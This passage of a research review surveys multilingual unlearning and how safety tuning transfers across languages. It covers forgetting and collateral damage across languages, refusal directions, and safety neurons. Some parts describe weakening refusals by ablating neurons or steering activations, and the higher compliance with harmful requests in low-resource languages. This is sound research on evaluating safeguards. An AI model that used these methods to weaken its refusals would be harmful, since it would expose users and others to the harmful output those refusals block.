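| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Reference model | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Shao and colleagues call forgetting across languages incomplete, because scores were higher in the other languages than in the source language. Compared with the reference model, which never learned these facts, it was more than complete. All six methods fell below the reference in the other languages on ROUGE-L, exact match and a measure of similarity in meaning. (SimNPO's exact-match score was 0.065, against 0.074 for the reference.)

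The averages do hide some real failures. After gradient difference in Bengali, for example, the English score on the forgotten facts was still 0.52.

### Why the results differ

Dividing the average drop in the other languages by the average drop in the source language makes the studies easier to compare, though the ratio is rough because they score answers on different scales. All the models in this table had learned the facts in every test language.

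| Study | Model | Forget set | Method | Drop in other languages, as % of drop in source language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farashah and colleagues | Aya-Expanse-8B | 40 of 4,000 questions | NPO | 13 |
| | | | Gradient difference | 36 |
| | | | GradDiff-KL | 54 |
| Xiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 40 of 4,000 questions | DPO | 23 |
| | Gemma2-9B | 40 of 4,000 questions | DPO | 23 |
| Shao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 500 of 1,000 facts | Gradient difference | 90 |
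| | | | NPO | 96 |

The language in which the models learned the facts can't explain these differences, although it helps explain Xiang and colleagues' single-language results. The choice of measure probably explains a little of the difference. Exact match gives almost the same ratios as ROUGE-L for Shao and colleagues' models, so lenient scoring did not produce their result. But the per-token probabilities that Farashah and colleagues report may understate how often their model stopped giving the right answer.

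Training strength is probably a large part of the explanation. In Aya-Expanse, gradient difference and GradDiff-KL both brought the source-language score to about zero but left average scores of 0.60 and 0.44 in the other languages. Once the source-language score is near zero, further changes to the model can lower scores in other languages without changing it. NPO had the least effect outside the source language in Aya-Expanse and almost the most in Llama. The difference in β fits this reversal, since NPO's gradient shrinks much sooner with β = 1 than with 0.1 or 0.5. Shao and colleagues also tried learning rates two to ten times higher than Xiang and colleagues used, and selected models partly for low source-language scores on the forgotten facts.

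The size of the forget set may matter too. Suppose the unlearning gradient for each fact is the sum of a part common to all the facts and a part specific to that fact. If the specific parts point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of facts, while the total of the common part grows in proportion to the number. Going from 40 facts to 500 would then make the common part √12.5, or about 3.5, times as large relative to the specific parts. If the common part changes something as general as how the model recalls details about named things, it would plausibly affect many languages. The retain set would limit that change in the source language but not directly in the others.

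This is only a hypothesis, because none of these studies varied the size of the forget set across languages while keeping everything else the same. The other three models also differ from Llama in their training data and probably in how closely they connect languages.

Averages over languages also do not show whether the same facts survive in every language. Suppose a model forgets 90 percent of the facts in each of ten languages. If the same facts survive in all of them, 10 percent remain available. If survival in each language is independent, a fact disappears from all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so about 65 percent remain available to someone who tries every language. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of problem by evaluating how consistently unlearning removes knowledge across pairs of languages instead of scoring each language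 separately.

### Removing a subspace

Lizzo and Heck report that most unlearning methods fail to remove facts in languages other than the one used for unlearning. They used TOFU's largest forget set, which has 400 questions about 20 authors, and tested English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also written in Latin letters. Of seven methods tested between English and Spanish on Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya-23, only their own, UNLEARN, reached a forget quality above 0.1 across languages.

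The other six methods also failed in English after unlearning in English, so their problem was not specific to crossing languages. Some of them ruined the model. Gradient ascent in English, for example, reduced Llama 3's general ability to zero and its forget quality in Spanish from about 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻²¹, so the model resembled the reference even less than it had before unlearning. Such a model could probably no longer state the facts in Spanish. The results show that the methods failed to imitate a model that never learned the facts, but they do not show that the facts remained available. They are therefore compatible with the wide propagation that Shao and colleagues found.

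UNLEARN works on the weights more directly. It trains small updates on the forget questions, one layer at a time, to find the directions in weight space that the model uses for them. It then separates these from directions that the model also uses for other tasks, and removes only those specific to the forget questions. After unlearning in English, all three models passed the test in Spanish and Italian. Llama 3 and Aya-23 failed in Hindi, with a forget quality of about 0.04, but passed in romanized Hindi, with 0.17 and 0.15. As with knowledge edits, a shared script seems to help the change carry over to other languages.

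With each script counted as a separate language, UNLEARN passed only 9 of 20 cross-language tests on Llama 3 and 12 of 34 on Aya-23. On both models, it passed every test between English, Spanish and Italian.

Lizzo and Heck also divided the directions for the forget questions into those shared by all the languages and those specific to one. When they removed the shared directions, the model passed the forgetting test in every language. When they removed the directions specific to one language, it passed in that language and showed little forgetting in the others. Apparently the model can't answer without both parts. If the result holds up, a developer could choose whether forgetting spreads across languages or stays in one by choosing which part to remove.

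So far the evidence comes only from the method's inventors, and their tables disagree in places. For example, UNLEARN's forget quality for Mixtral in English is listed as both 0.334 and 0.215. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy* reports results from the same experiments, so it is not a replication. It does add a check on the translations, in which bilingual reviewers approved 93 to 99 percent of a sample of 400 in each language or script. Translation errors are therefore unlikely to explain the large differences between languages.

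### Unlearning in several languages at once

A simpler way to increase propagation is to use forget sets in several languages. Lizzo and Heck unlearned jointly in all their languages except one, then tested the one left out. This usually gave a higher forget quality than unlearning in any single other language. For example, they tested Magistral, a newer model from the maker of Mixtral, in romanized Chinese. Joint unlearning scored 0.180, compared with at most 0.092 for unlearning in any one other language or script and 0.219 for unlearning in romanized Chinese itself. The joint set presumably included Chinese in its usual script, which would make this test easier.

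Xiang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion with a measure that is easier to interpret. In Qwen models that had learned the facts in all five languages, unlearning in one language lowered scores in the others by 20 points on average, from about 96. Unlearning in three languages lowered scores in the remaining two by 72 points. For Gemma, the drops were 20 and 61 points. Unlearning in three languages also uses three times as many forget examples, so some of the larger drop may come from extra training rather than the variety of languages. Either way, a developer who cannot prepare a forget set in every language should get better coverage from three languages than from one.

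### Suppression or erasure

Suppressed knowledge is still in the model's weights, but the model no longer produces it. Erasure removes the knowledge from the weights. The scores above can't distinguish the two because they measure only how the model responds to particular questions.

To look for a difference inside the model, Xiang and colleagues compared each layer's representation of the same question before and after unlearning, taken at the last token before the model begins its answer. The representation hardly changed in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, apart from a somewhat larger shift in Chinese. It changed sharply only in the later layers, where the model prepares its output. The representations of an English question and its translations also stayed similar to each other in the early and middle layers.

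After unlearning, the model's representations of the questions moved to a new position, away from those of both the original model and the fine-tuned one. If unlearning had erased the facts, one might expect the representations to return to where they were before the model learned them. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning mainly suppresses the answer. Cosine similarity alone is weak evidence for this, since it is high even for unrelated questions and similar representations need not contain the same facts. But Xiang and colleagues also recovered about 50 percent of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma.

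A change in late layers can affect other languages even though these layers contain many of the language-specific neurons. Training may teach the model a general signal to withhold answers about certain authors, which late layers then turn into "I don't know" or a wrong answer in whichever language the user writes. That would explain how unlearning in English could lower a Turkish score by 55 points while leaving the representations in earlier layers nearly unchanged.

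Propagation is therefore weaker evidence of erasure than it might appear. If a model stops naming Mombasa in both English and Swahili, it may have lost the fact, or it may have learned to withhold it in both languages. Lizzo and Heck similarly distinguish behavioural forgetting from making information inaccessible. They recommend first testing the model with paraphrases, translations and other scripts, then deliberately trying to extract the information. For a request to erase personal data, a developer's model would need to pass the extraction tests too, because someone with access to the weights can do more than ask it questions.

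## What does unlearning damage in other languages?

Unlearning can destroy knowledge that the developer wanted to keep, and in some experiments most of this damage occurred in languages absent from the training data. Estimates of the damage vary widely. In one benchmark, a common method erased about half of the neighbouring facts in other languages, while another study found losses of about one point out of 100.

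### Facts close to the forgotten ones

The strongest evidence of damage comes from the matched pairs in CLLPU, Shao and colleagues' benchmark. In one pair, the model should forget facts about Hurricane Helene but keep facts about Hurricane Milton. The table gives average ROUGE-L scores on the facts to keep when the model should forget the target facts in every language.

| | Uses retain data | Source language | Other nine languages |
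|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | Yes | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| NPO | Yes | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | Yes | 0.78 | 0.43 |

After unlearning with NPO, the score on neighbouring facts fell by 0.02 in the source language, so a developer who tested only that language would conclude that those facts were safe. In the other languages, the score fell by about half, and exact matches fell from 0.70 to 0.28. The reference model never learned the target facts but still scored 0.76 on the neighbouring ones, so the losses come from the unlearning methods and not from the absence of the target facts.

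The gap between languages probably arises because the retain data are all in the source language, as in the example of Pavel Orsini. Under the approximation used earlier for competing languages, one step of gradient difference in language s changes the loss on the Milton question in language t by about

ΔL ≈ η (m_t · h_s) − ηλ (m_t · m_s).

Here h and m are the gradients for the Helene and Milton questions, the subscripts give the language, η is the step size and λ is the weight on the retain data. The first term is the damage, which is large when the two questions depend on the same weights in the same way. The second term is the repair, which has its full effect in the source language because m_t · m_s is then the squared length of m_s. In another language, the repair works only to the extent that the two versions of the Milton question have similar gradients.

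Suppose a model has one weight for storm facts in any language, one for English and one for Japanese. Let the loss gradients be (3, 1, 0) for the Helene question in English, (2, 3, 0) for the Milton question in English and (2, 0, 3) for the Milton question in Japanese. With η = 0.01 and λ = 1, one step raises the loss on the English Helene question by 0.01, as intended, and lowers the loss on the English Milton question by 0.04. But the step also raises the loss on the Japanese Milton question by 0.02.

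The results for gradient ascent fit this explanation. It uses no retain data, and it did about equal damage in the source language and in other languages. Gradient difference does use retain data, but its forget term never fades, so that term probably overwhelmed the repair.

Retain data also seem to protect facts better in the wording used for training than in other wordings. Shao and colleagues trained on one version of each question and tested on that version and three rewordings. In the source language, scores on the facts to keep were up to 20.7 points lower on the rewordings.

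### Trying to keep forgetting in one language

CLLPU's second setting, the stress test of confinement, has 300 other target facts, each tied to one language. These are the ROUGE-L scores:

| | Target facts, source language | Target facts, other languages | Neighbours, source language | Neighbours, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Low | High | High | High |
| Before unlearning | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
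| Gradient ascent | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Gradient difference | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| SimNPO | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

No method came close to confining the forgetting to the source language. Gradient difference preserved the most, but the score on the target facts in the other languages was still only 0.18. Unlearning with NPO on Arabic text alone removed nearly all of the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts in the nine other languages, where the score averaged 0.030, compared with 0.596 in Arabic.

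English seems to have been a much less harmful source language. Shao and colleagues also had a language model grade the answers after unlearning in English. With NPO, the average grade for neighbouring facts in the other nine languages fell only from 0.79 to 0.74, while the grade for the target facts fell from 0.85 to 0.11. This result was close to ideal removal from every language, although the goal was to remove the facts only from English. The grader may be more lenient than ROUGE-L, but the two gave similar scores before unlearning, so leniency probably isn't the whole explanation.

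These results also count against one explanation from the previous section, that forgetting spread so widely in CLLPU because the forget set was large. Here each source language had only 30 target facts on average, yet NPO lowered the score in other languages to 0.10, about the same as the 0.11 it reached when unlearning 500 facts.

A developer could try to limit the spread by stopping as soon as the model has forgotten enough in the source language. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) used this stopping approach in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. They measured the probability a model assigned to the right answers, and considered forgetting complete when this fell to the level of a reference model that never learned them. They stopped each run at the first checkpoint that had gone 95 percent of the way to that level in the source language.

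They first applied this to 81 models that had each learned the facts in a single language, and tested them in 173 other combinations of language and script. On average, SimNPO went 82 percent of the way to the reference in those combinations. RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget text, went 64 percent of the way. Gradient difference went 111 percent of the way, so it made the right answers less likely than they were for a model that had never learned the facts.

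It is less surprising that forgetting spreads widely when everything a model knows in other languages came from the language being unlearned. Skow and colleagues also taught models the same facts in six languages, then used SimNPO to unlearn them in three. In the other three languages, the models were still 25 to 54 percent of the way above the reference on average, depending on the model and the languages. Early stopping therefore preserved some of the knowledge but did not confine the forgetting to the languages being unlearned.

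Forgetting can also be limited to the script used for unlearning, leaving the model able to answer in another script. In one example, a model was trained to unlearn the genre of an invented author using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi.

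### What general benchmarks miss

Developers often check for damage with a general benchmark. Shao and colleagues used Belebele, in which a model reads a short passage and picks one of four answers to a question about it. In the setting meant to confine forgetting, gradient ascent lowered average accuracy only from 0.809 to 0.787, even though the neighbouring facts were almost gone. Belebele can miss such losses because its passages contain the answers, so the model doesn't need to recall them.

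This was the only case in which Belebele accuracy stayed near normal. With every other combination of method and setting, it fell to between 0.53 and 0.72 (guessing would give 0.25). The benchmark detected serious harm, but it did not reliably identify the least harmful method. When the goal was to forget in every language, gradient difference had the highest accuracy (0.72) but scored only 0.21 on neighbouring facts in other languages. SimNPO had an accuracy of 0.61 but scored 0.43 on those facts.

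Testing in the source language alone would also have been misleading in Lizzo and Heck's experiments. Their utility score combines nine measures of what a model should still be able to do. These are the scores for Llama 3 after unlearning in English:

| | Utility in English | Utility in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Preference optimization | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 0.59 | 0.05 |
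| NPO | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| FLAT | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| UNLEARN | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Gradient difference left English almost intact but cut the Spanish score by more than 90 percent. The score may exaggerate the loss because it is a harmonic mean of nine measures, so it falls close to zero if any one of them does.

The paper's abstract gives a different impression, describing most methods as failing to remove facts outside the training language "even when utility remains high". That is true of Mistral, which the paper classes as an English-only model. For Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya-23, the tables show utility collapsing under several methods, as the paper's discussion acknowledges. The exact numbers also need some caution, because under gradient difference Mixtral and Aya-23 match to within 0.0002 on three of the four utility scores, which would be a surprising coincidence for two different models.

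Lizzo and Heck's UNLEARN did the least damage of the methods that achieved any forgetting across languages, but the damage varied by language. After unlearning in English, Aya-23 kept 92 percent of its utility in English, 88 percent in Italian and 81 percent in Spanish, but only 65 percent in Hindi and 54 percent in Chinese. Hindi and Chinese, where the model lost the most utility, were also the languages in which it failed the forgetting test.

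### Studies that found less damage

Farashah and colleagues tested Aya-Expanse-8B on questions about the 198 invented authors it was supposed to remember. Averaging their results over languages gives these probabilities per token of the correct answer:

| | Source language | Other nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Gradient difference | 0.74 | 0.87 |
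| GradDiff-KL | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Here unlearning damaged the source language most, the reverse of the pattern for NPO and SimNPO in CLLPU. NPO did hardly any harm, although its objective, as written in the paper, contains no retain data. The losses from the other two methods are again larger than they look, because a drop from 0.95 to 0.87 per token reduces the chance of an exact 20-token answer from about 36 percent to 6 percent.

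They also measured perplexity on 500 sentences of ordinary web text in each language. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Averaged over the ten languages, it rose least after unlearning in English (0.55) and most after unlearning in Farsi (1.44). In four of the ten cases, the largest rise was in a language other than the one used for unlearning: Indonesian after unlearning in English or French, Farsi after Hindi, and Japanese after Korean. The seriousness of these rises is hard to judge without the starting values, since a rise of 1 would be large from a perplexity of 5 but trivial from 50.

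Unlearning stereotypes instead of facts markedly raised perplexity on Japanese text, whichever language the unlearning was done in. Some languages may be more easily damaged than others.

Unlearning can also affect which language a model answers in. After unlearning in Indonesian with gradient difference, Aya-Expanse answered in English when asked in Indonesian where an author was born. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) scores such language mixing separately for English-only and multilingual unlearning. Skow and colleagues found that 7 to 13 percent of their unlearned models' answers mixed languages, though some of this mixing may have been present before unlearning.

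Xiang and colleagues found the least damage. In a Qwen model that had learned the facts in all five of their languages, unlearning in one language lowered retain-set scores by 3 to 5 points out of 100 in that language and by an average of 1 point in the other four. Forget-set scores in those four languages fell by about 20 points, so the side effects there were small even though the unlearning had an effect.

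### Why the estimates differ

The three studies trained their models quite differently:

| | Facts to forget | Learning rate | Protection for other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | 500 of 1,000 | 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ | One retain fact for each forget fact (none for gradient ascent) |
| Farashah and colleagues | 40 of 4,000 questions | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Retain questions, sometimes with a penalty for changing the model (neither for NPO) |
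| Xiang and colleagues | 40 of 4,000 questions | 0.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Ten retain questions for each forget question, with a penalty for changing the model |

The study with the gentlest training and the most protection found the least damage. Shao and colleagues also chose their training settings using only source-language scores on target and neighbouring facts, so their procedure would not have rejected a model that had become useless in Thai. Their results are a fair picture of what happens when a developer never checks other languages, but a poor estimate of the minimum damage unlearning must cause.

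A further test suggests that their training went too far even in the source language. The team compared forgotten answers with answers to similar questions that the model had never seen, and measured how often the model gave the forgotten answer a higher probability. Ideally this happens half the time. It happened 46 percent of the time in the reference model but only 20 percent after NPO in the setting with 500 target facts, so NPO had usually made the forgotten answers less likely than answers the model had never learned.

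The choice of test questions probably matters less. CLLPU's neighbours closely match the target facts, but TOFU's retain questions also cover similar facts about other invented authors. The studies also used different base models, and none varied training strength alone while measuring damage in every language, so it remains uncertain how much of the difference training strength explains.

Studies also disagree about whether unlearning in more languages causes more damage. Skow and colleagues report that using forget data in every language increased the damage to retained facts and to the quality of multilingual text. When Xiang and colleagues unlearned in all five languages at once, retain scores fell by only 1 point in each. Their retain data covered the same languages as their forget data, which may have protected the model.

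Skow and colleagues therefore propose unlearning in a few well-chosen languages. Their method, COVER, compares how a model represents harmless sentences and their translations, and picks source languages whose representations best match those of the remaining languages. On new forget sets, COVER left 8 to 27 percent less of the targeted knowledge in the remaining languages than an average choice of three languages did. Compared with three arbitrary sets of languages, it raised the share of answers meant to be retained that the model still gave from 74 to 80 percent in Llama and from 69 to 71 percent in Aya, but lowered it from 75 to 72 percent in Qwen.

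The team also tried weighting some source languages more than others. In Llama, this cut the share of answers that fully disclosed a forgotten fact from 32 to 26 percent, but the share of gibberish rose from 6 to 18 percent. In Qwen, both disclosure and gibberish fell.

### Removing shared or language-specific directions

Lizzo and Heck confined forgetting to one language in an experiment that separated shared directions from language-specific ones. They used UNLEARN to find the directions in weight space for the forget questions in each language. The overlap between languages was the shared subspace. The rest of each language's directions, at right angles to the shared ones, formed that language's residual. They then removed either the shared subspace or one residual from the model's weights by projection.

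In its simplest form, projection replaces the weights w with

w′ = w − UUᵀw,

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the part to remove. The new weights have no component along those directions and are the same as before in every direction at right angles to them. LangEdit uses a projection to restrict a new edit, whereas UNLEARN uses one to delete something already in the weights.

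Suppose the space has a shared direction, an English direction and a Swahili direction, and the weights that encode Dorrit Kamau's birthplace have components (2, 1, 1) along them, in that order. Suppose also that an English answer needs the shared and English components, and a Swahili answer needs the shared and Swahili components. Removing the shared direction leaves (0, 1, 1), which blocks both answers. Removing the English direction leaves (2, 0, 1), which blocks only the English answer.

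The forgetting results followed this pattern, and removing the shared subspace left most of the model's utility intact. Removing one language's residual modestly reduced utility in that language and barely affected the others. Under this interpretation, removing a residual blocks access to a fact from one language but leaves most of the fact in the weights. That could suit a rule that applies to one language, but it would not satisfy a request to erase personal data.

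This evidence for confinement is promising but limited. The method's inventors ran the experiment themselves, using only a few languages and fictitious facts taught by fine-tuning. They present the results in a chart without giving the scores. Their utility measure also leaves out closely matched neighbours like those in CLLPU, where a general benchmark missed severe damage.

Changing only some layers might be a simpler way to control the spread, since a model's middle layers seem to be more widely shared between languages than its late ones. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the choice of layer matters a great deal. An update at layer 30 left accuracy on the English forget set at 86.0 percent, about the same as before unlearning. The study also reports a case in which the model's general multilingual abilities collapsed entirely. It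 looks for layers where an update removes a concept from every language with little damage, so it does not test whether choosing certain layers can keep unlearning from spreading between languages.

Two other natural ways to confine unlearning would be to train only adapters, which are small modules added to a model, or only the weights in one language's pruning mask. Published tests of either idea for this purpose are hard to find. Lizzo and Heck describe the 2024 method of Choi, Min and Choo as using language-specific adapters, whereas Skow and colleagues describe it as a change to the retain objective. Both say the method was meant to make forgetting work across languages.

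## Does safety tuning in one language protect the others?

Safety tuning in one language often gives some protection in others, but the amount varies widely between languages and models. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that models tuned mainly in English refused harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages. By 2026, the most cautious open models complied with fewer than 1 percent of translated harmful requests in a test covering 60 languages, while other models were still clearly less reliable in low-resource languages. However, a low compliance rate in Swahili doesn't show that the protection spread from English, because the developer may have used Swahili safety data too.

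### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Some of the best evidence of transfer comes from a task other than refusal. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models to avoid toxic text, using only English examples. They used DPO, the method that Xiang and colleagues later used for unlearning. Each of the 24,576 training examples had a prompt, a non-toxic continuation to prefer and a toxic one to avoid. The team then had the models continue prompts in 17 languages, 25 times each, and counted the prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic. These are the averages for five of the models, in percent:

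| Model | Weights trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion weights | All | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | All | 45.6 | 6.3 |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | Adapters | 49.2 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Adapters | 64.2 | 20.1 |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | Adapters | 56.8 | 23.2 |

The larger models probably improved less because the team trained only adapters for them, which amounted to under 2 percent of the weights. All the models became somewhat less fluent.

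To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked at the feedforward neurons of mGPT. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, its value vector, to the representation. They trained a toxicity classifier on English comments and picked the 100 value vectors most similar to it. Of the 100 neurons with these vectors, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

Several of the 36 value vectors made words with related meanings more likely in many languages. One promoted words for women and girls in Spanish, German and Russian. Toxic prompts in other languages also activated the corresponding neurons. Lowering the activations of these 36 neurons, out of nearly 200,000, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. English preference tuning also reduced their activations in every language.

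The amount of transfer depended on how similarly mGPT represented a language and English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by how often a sentence's representation could be used to pick out its English translation from 200 candidates. Its correlation with the reduction in toxicity was 0.73, so it accounts for about half of the variation in that reduction between languages. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. These languages also had the least pretraining text, so the result can't separate the effect of similar representations from the effect of a language's share of the pretraining text.

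Refusal may transfer less easily than reduced toxicity. A model can become less toxic by making certain words less likely, whatever the user wants, but to refuse well it has to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one that may use the same words. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies that found little transfer of refusals.

### A refusal direction shared between languages

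Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied refusal directly. They translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. Let h(x) be a model's representation of request x at a chosen layer, taken at a token near the start of the reply. The refusal direction in language t is the difference between two averages:

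r_t = mean of h(x) over harmful requests − mean of h(x) over harmless requests.

The model tended to refuse the harmful requests used in this calculation, so the direction shows how the model's representation of a request it is about to refuse differs from that of an ordinary request.

The refusal directions for different languages were nearly parallel. When the team strengthened the English direction while Gemma-2-9B was running, compliance with harmful requests fell to zero in most languages, and from 58 to 28 percent in Yoruba. Weakening the direction raised compliance. Directions from other languages, such as German and Thai, had much the same effects. These experiments changed activations, not weights, but they suggest how safety tuning could spread between languages. If English tuning teaches a model to refuse by using this direction, the model could use the same direction to refuse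 requests in other languages.

Even so, the unmodified models were much safer in some languages than in others. The table gives compliance rates on 572 harmful requests, in percent:

| | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

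Wang and colleagues conclude that the models refuse in the same way across languages but separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. Harmful requests that the models answered lay between the harmful and harmless groups. The team measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares a request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and one near 0 means they overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in the four other languages tested.

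However, this measure does not explain the differences among those four. Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 against 0.22), even though Llama complied with 83 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4 percent in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful requests in Yoruba form a compact group, which would raise the score even though the group is poorly separated from the harmless requests.

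### Safety neurons shared with English

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for the particular weights that support refusals. They use the word "neuron" for a single row or column of the weight matrices in the attention layers, whereas the neurons described so far are in feedforward blocks. They define a neuron's importance on a dataset as the average distance that the model's output moves without it:

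I(N) = mean over x of ‖f(x) − f_N(x)‖,

where f(x) is the normal output and f_N(x) is the output with neuron N switched off. The team computed this on 802 harmful requests paired with refusals, and on 1,000 ordinary requests paired with normal answers. A language's monolingual safety neurons are those that rank in the top 3 percent of their layer on the first set but not on the second. Subtracting the second list removes neurons that matter for processing the language in general. The shared safety neurons of Bengali, for example, are the intersection of its safety neurons with those of English.

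Switching off monolingual safety neurons raised the average compliance rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 30 to 67 percent on AdvBench-x, a set of translated harmful requests. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it by about 1 point. Switching off only the shared neurons raised the rate in languages other than English from 34 to 41 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the shared neurons to refuse requests in these languages. But across two models and two benchmarks, switching off the shared neurons produced only between a sixth and a little over a third of the increase produced by switching off the full monolingual sets. The comparison is rough because the sets differ in size and only one of the averages includes English, but neurons outside the shared set could still contribute substantially to refusals.

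The study also reports that languages with fewer safety neurons have weaker protection, but its overlap figures are hard to reconcile with this. On average, 94.7 percent of the top neurons for ordinary English requests were also top neurons for harmful ones, compared with 91.0 percent in Bengali. If both lists are the same length, as a top-3-percent rule implies, removing the shared neurons leaves 5.3 percent of the list in English and 9.0 percent in Bengali, so English would have fewer safety neurons than Bengali.

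For safety tuning, Zhang and colleagues trained only the English safety neurons, about half a percent of the weights. Each training step was

w ← w − η M ⊙ ∇L,

where M is 1 for weights that belong to those neurons and 0 for all others, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The training data were the 802 English requests with refusals, plus translations into other languages. The aim was for requests in those languages to make more use of neurons that already supported refusals in English. On MultiJail, another set of translated harmful requests, compliance fell in every language shown (in percent):

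| | English | Chinese | Korean | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, before | 2.2 | 6.0 | 13.3 | 19.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, after | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 9.8 | 11.7 | 30.5 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 2.2 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 6.0 |

The choice of neurons mattered more in Qwen3-8B than in Llama. Averaged over seven languages, Llama's compliance rate on MultiJail fell from 31.5 to 2.2 percent with the selected neurons and to 13.1 percent with random ones, so random neurons gave nearly two thirds of the improvement. Random neurons gave almost none of the improvement in Qwen3-8B.

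The training did little harm to general ability. On multilingual tests of mathematics and general knowledge, Gemma's and Qwen's scores changed by between −0.9 and +1.3 points. Training all of Gemma's weights, by contrast, reduced its general knowledge score from 79.0 to 12.9 percent. That is below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so this run may have gone wrong in a way that ordinary safety tuning would not.

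Because the training data included translations, these results do not show what English tuning does alone. The team tested that separately by leaving out the translations. Average compliance rates over English and six other languages changed as follows, in percent:

| | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 → 7.2 | 31.5 → 11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 → 12.2 | 19.9 → 21.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.8 → 42.9 | 10.9 → 23.5 |

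Safety tuning in English protected Llama substantially, made little difference to Qwen, and made Gemma much less safe. Gemma's result is odd because training on refusals should not make a model comply more. One possible reason is that the tuning damaged the model in general.

Tuning in several languages protected an unseen language much better. When the team left only Bengali out of the training data, Llama's compliance rate in Bengali fell from 66–73 percent to 13–15 percent, depending on the benchmark. Including Bengali lowered it further, to 6 percent or less. Unlearning also spread further when it used several source languages. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper appears to swap some of the starting scores between the two benchmarks and lists identical results for Gemma and Llama after training with one kind of adapter.

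### Missing refusals or missing recognition?

Protection may be weak in a language because the model lacks a working refusal mechanism in that language, as Zhang and colleagues suggest when they point to a shortage of safety neurons. Alternatively, the mechanism may be shared across languages, as Wang and colleagues argue, but the model may fail to recognize the request as harmful. A third possibility is that the model recognizes the harm, but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal.

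Compliance rates cannot distinguish these explanations, because in each case the model answers a request it should refuse. A better test would apply a direction that marks harmful requests in high-resource languages to requests in the weakly protected language. It should measure both how well the direction separates harmful from harmless requests and whether strengthening it makes the model refuse.

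| Does the direction separate the requests? | Does strengthening it produce refusals? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model does not recognize the harm |
| Yes | Yes | It recognizes the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal |
| Yes | No | The refusal mechanism is missing or disconnected |
| No | No | Both recognition and refusal may be missing |

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, ran a test of this kind on three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in medium-resource ones and 43.9 percent in low-resource ones. The team computed a direction v from ten high-resource languages, much as Wang and colleagues had done, and gave each request the score

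s(x) = h(x) · v.

Separation was measured as the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. This would be 0.5 if the direction carried no information, and it was above 0.85 in most languages. Some languages had good separation but very few refusals, so a complete failure to recognize harm can't explain those cases.

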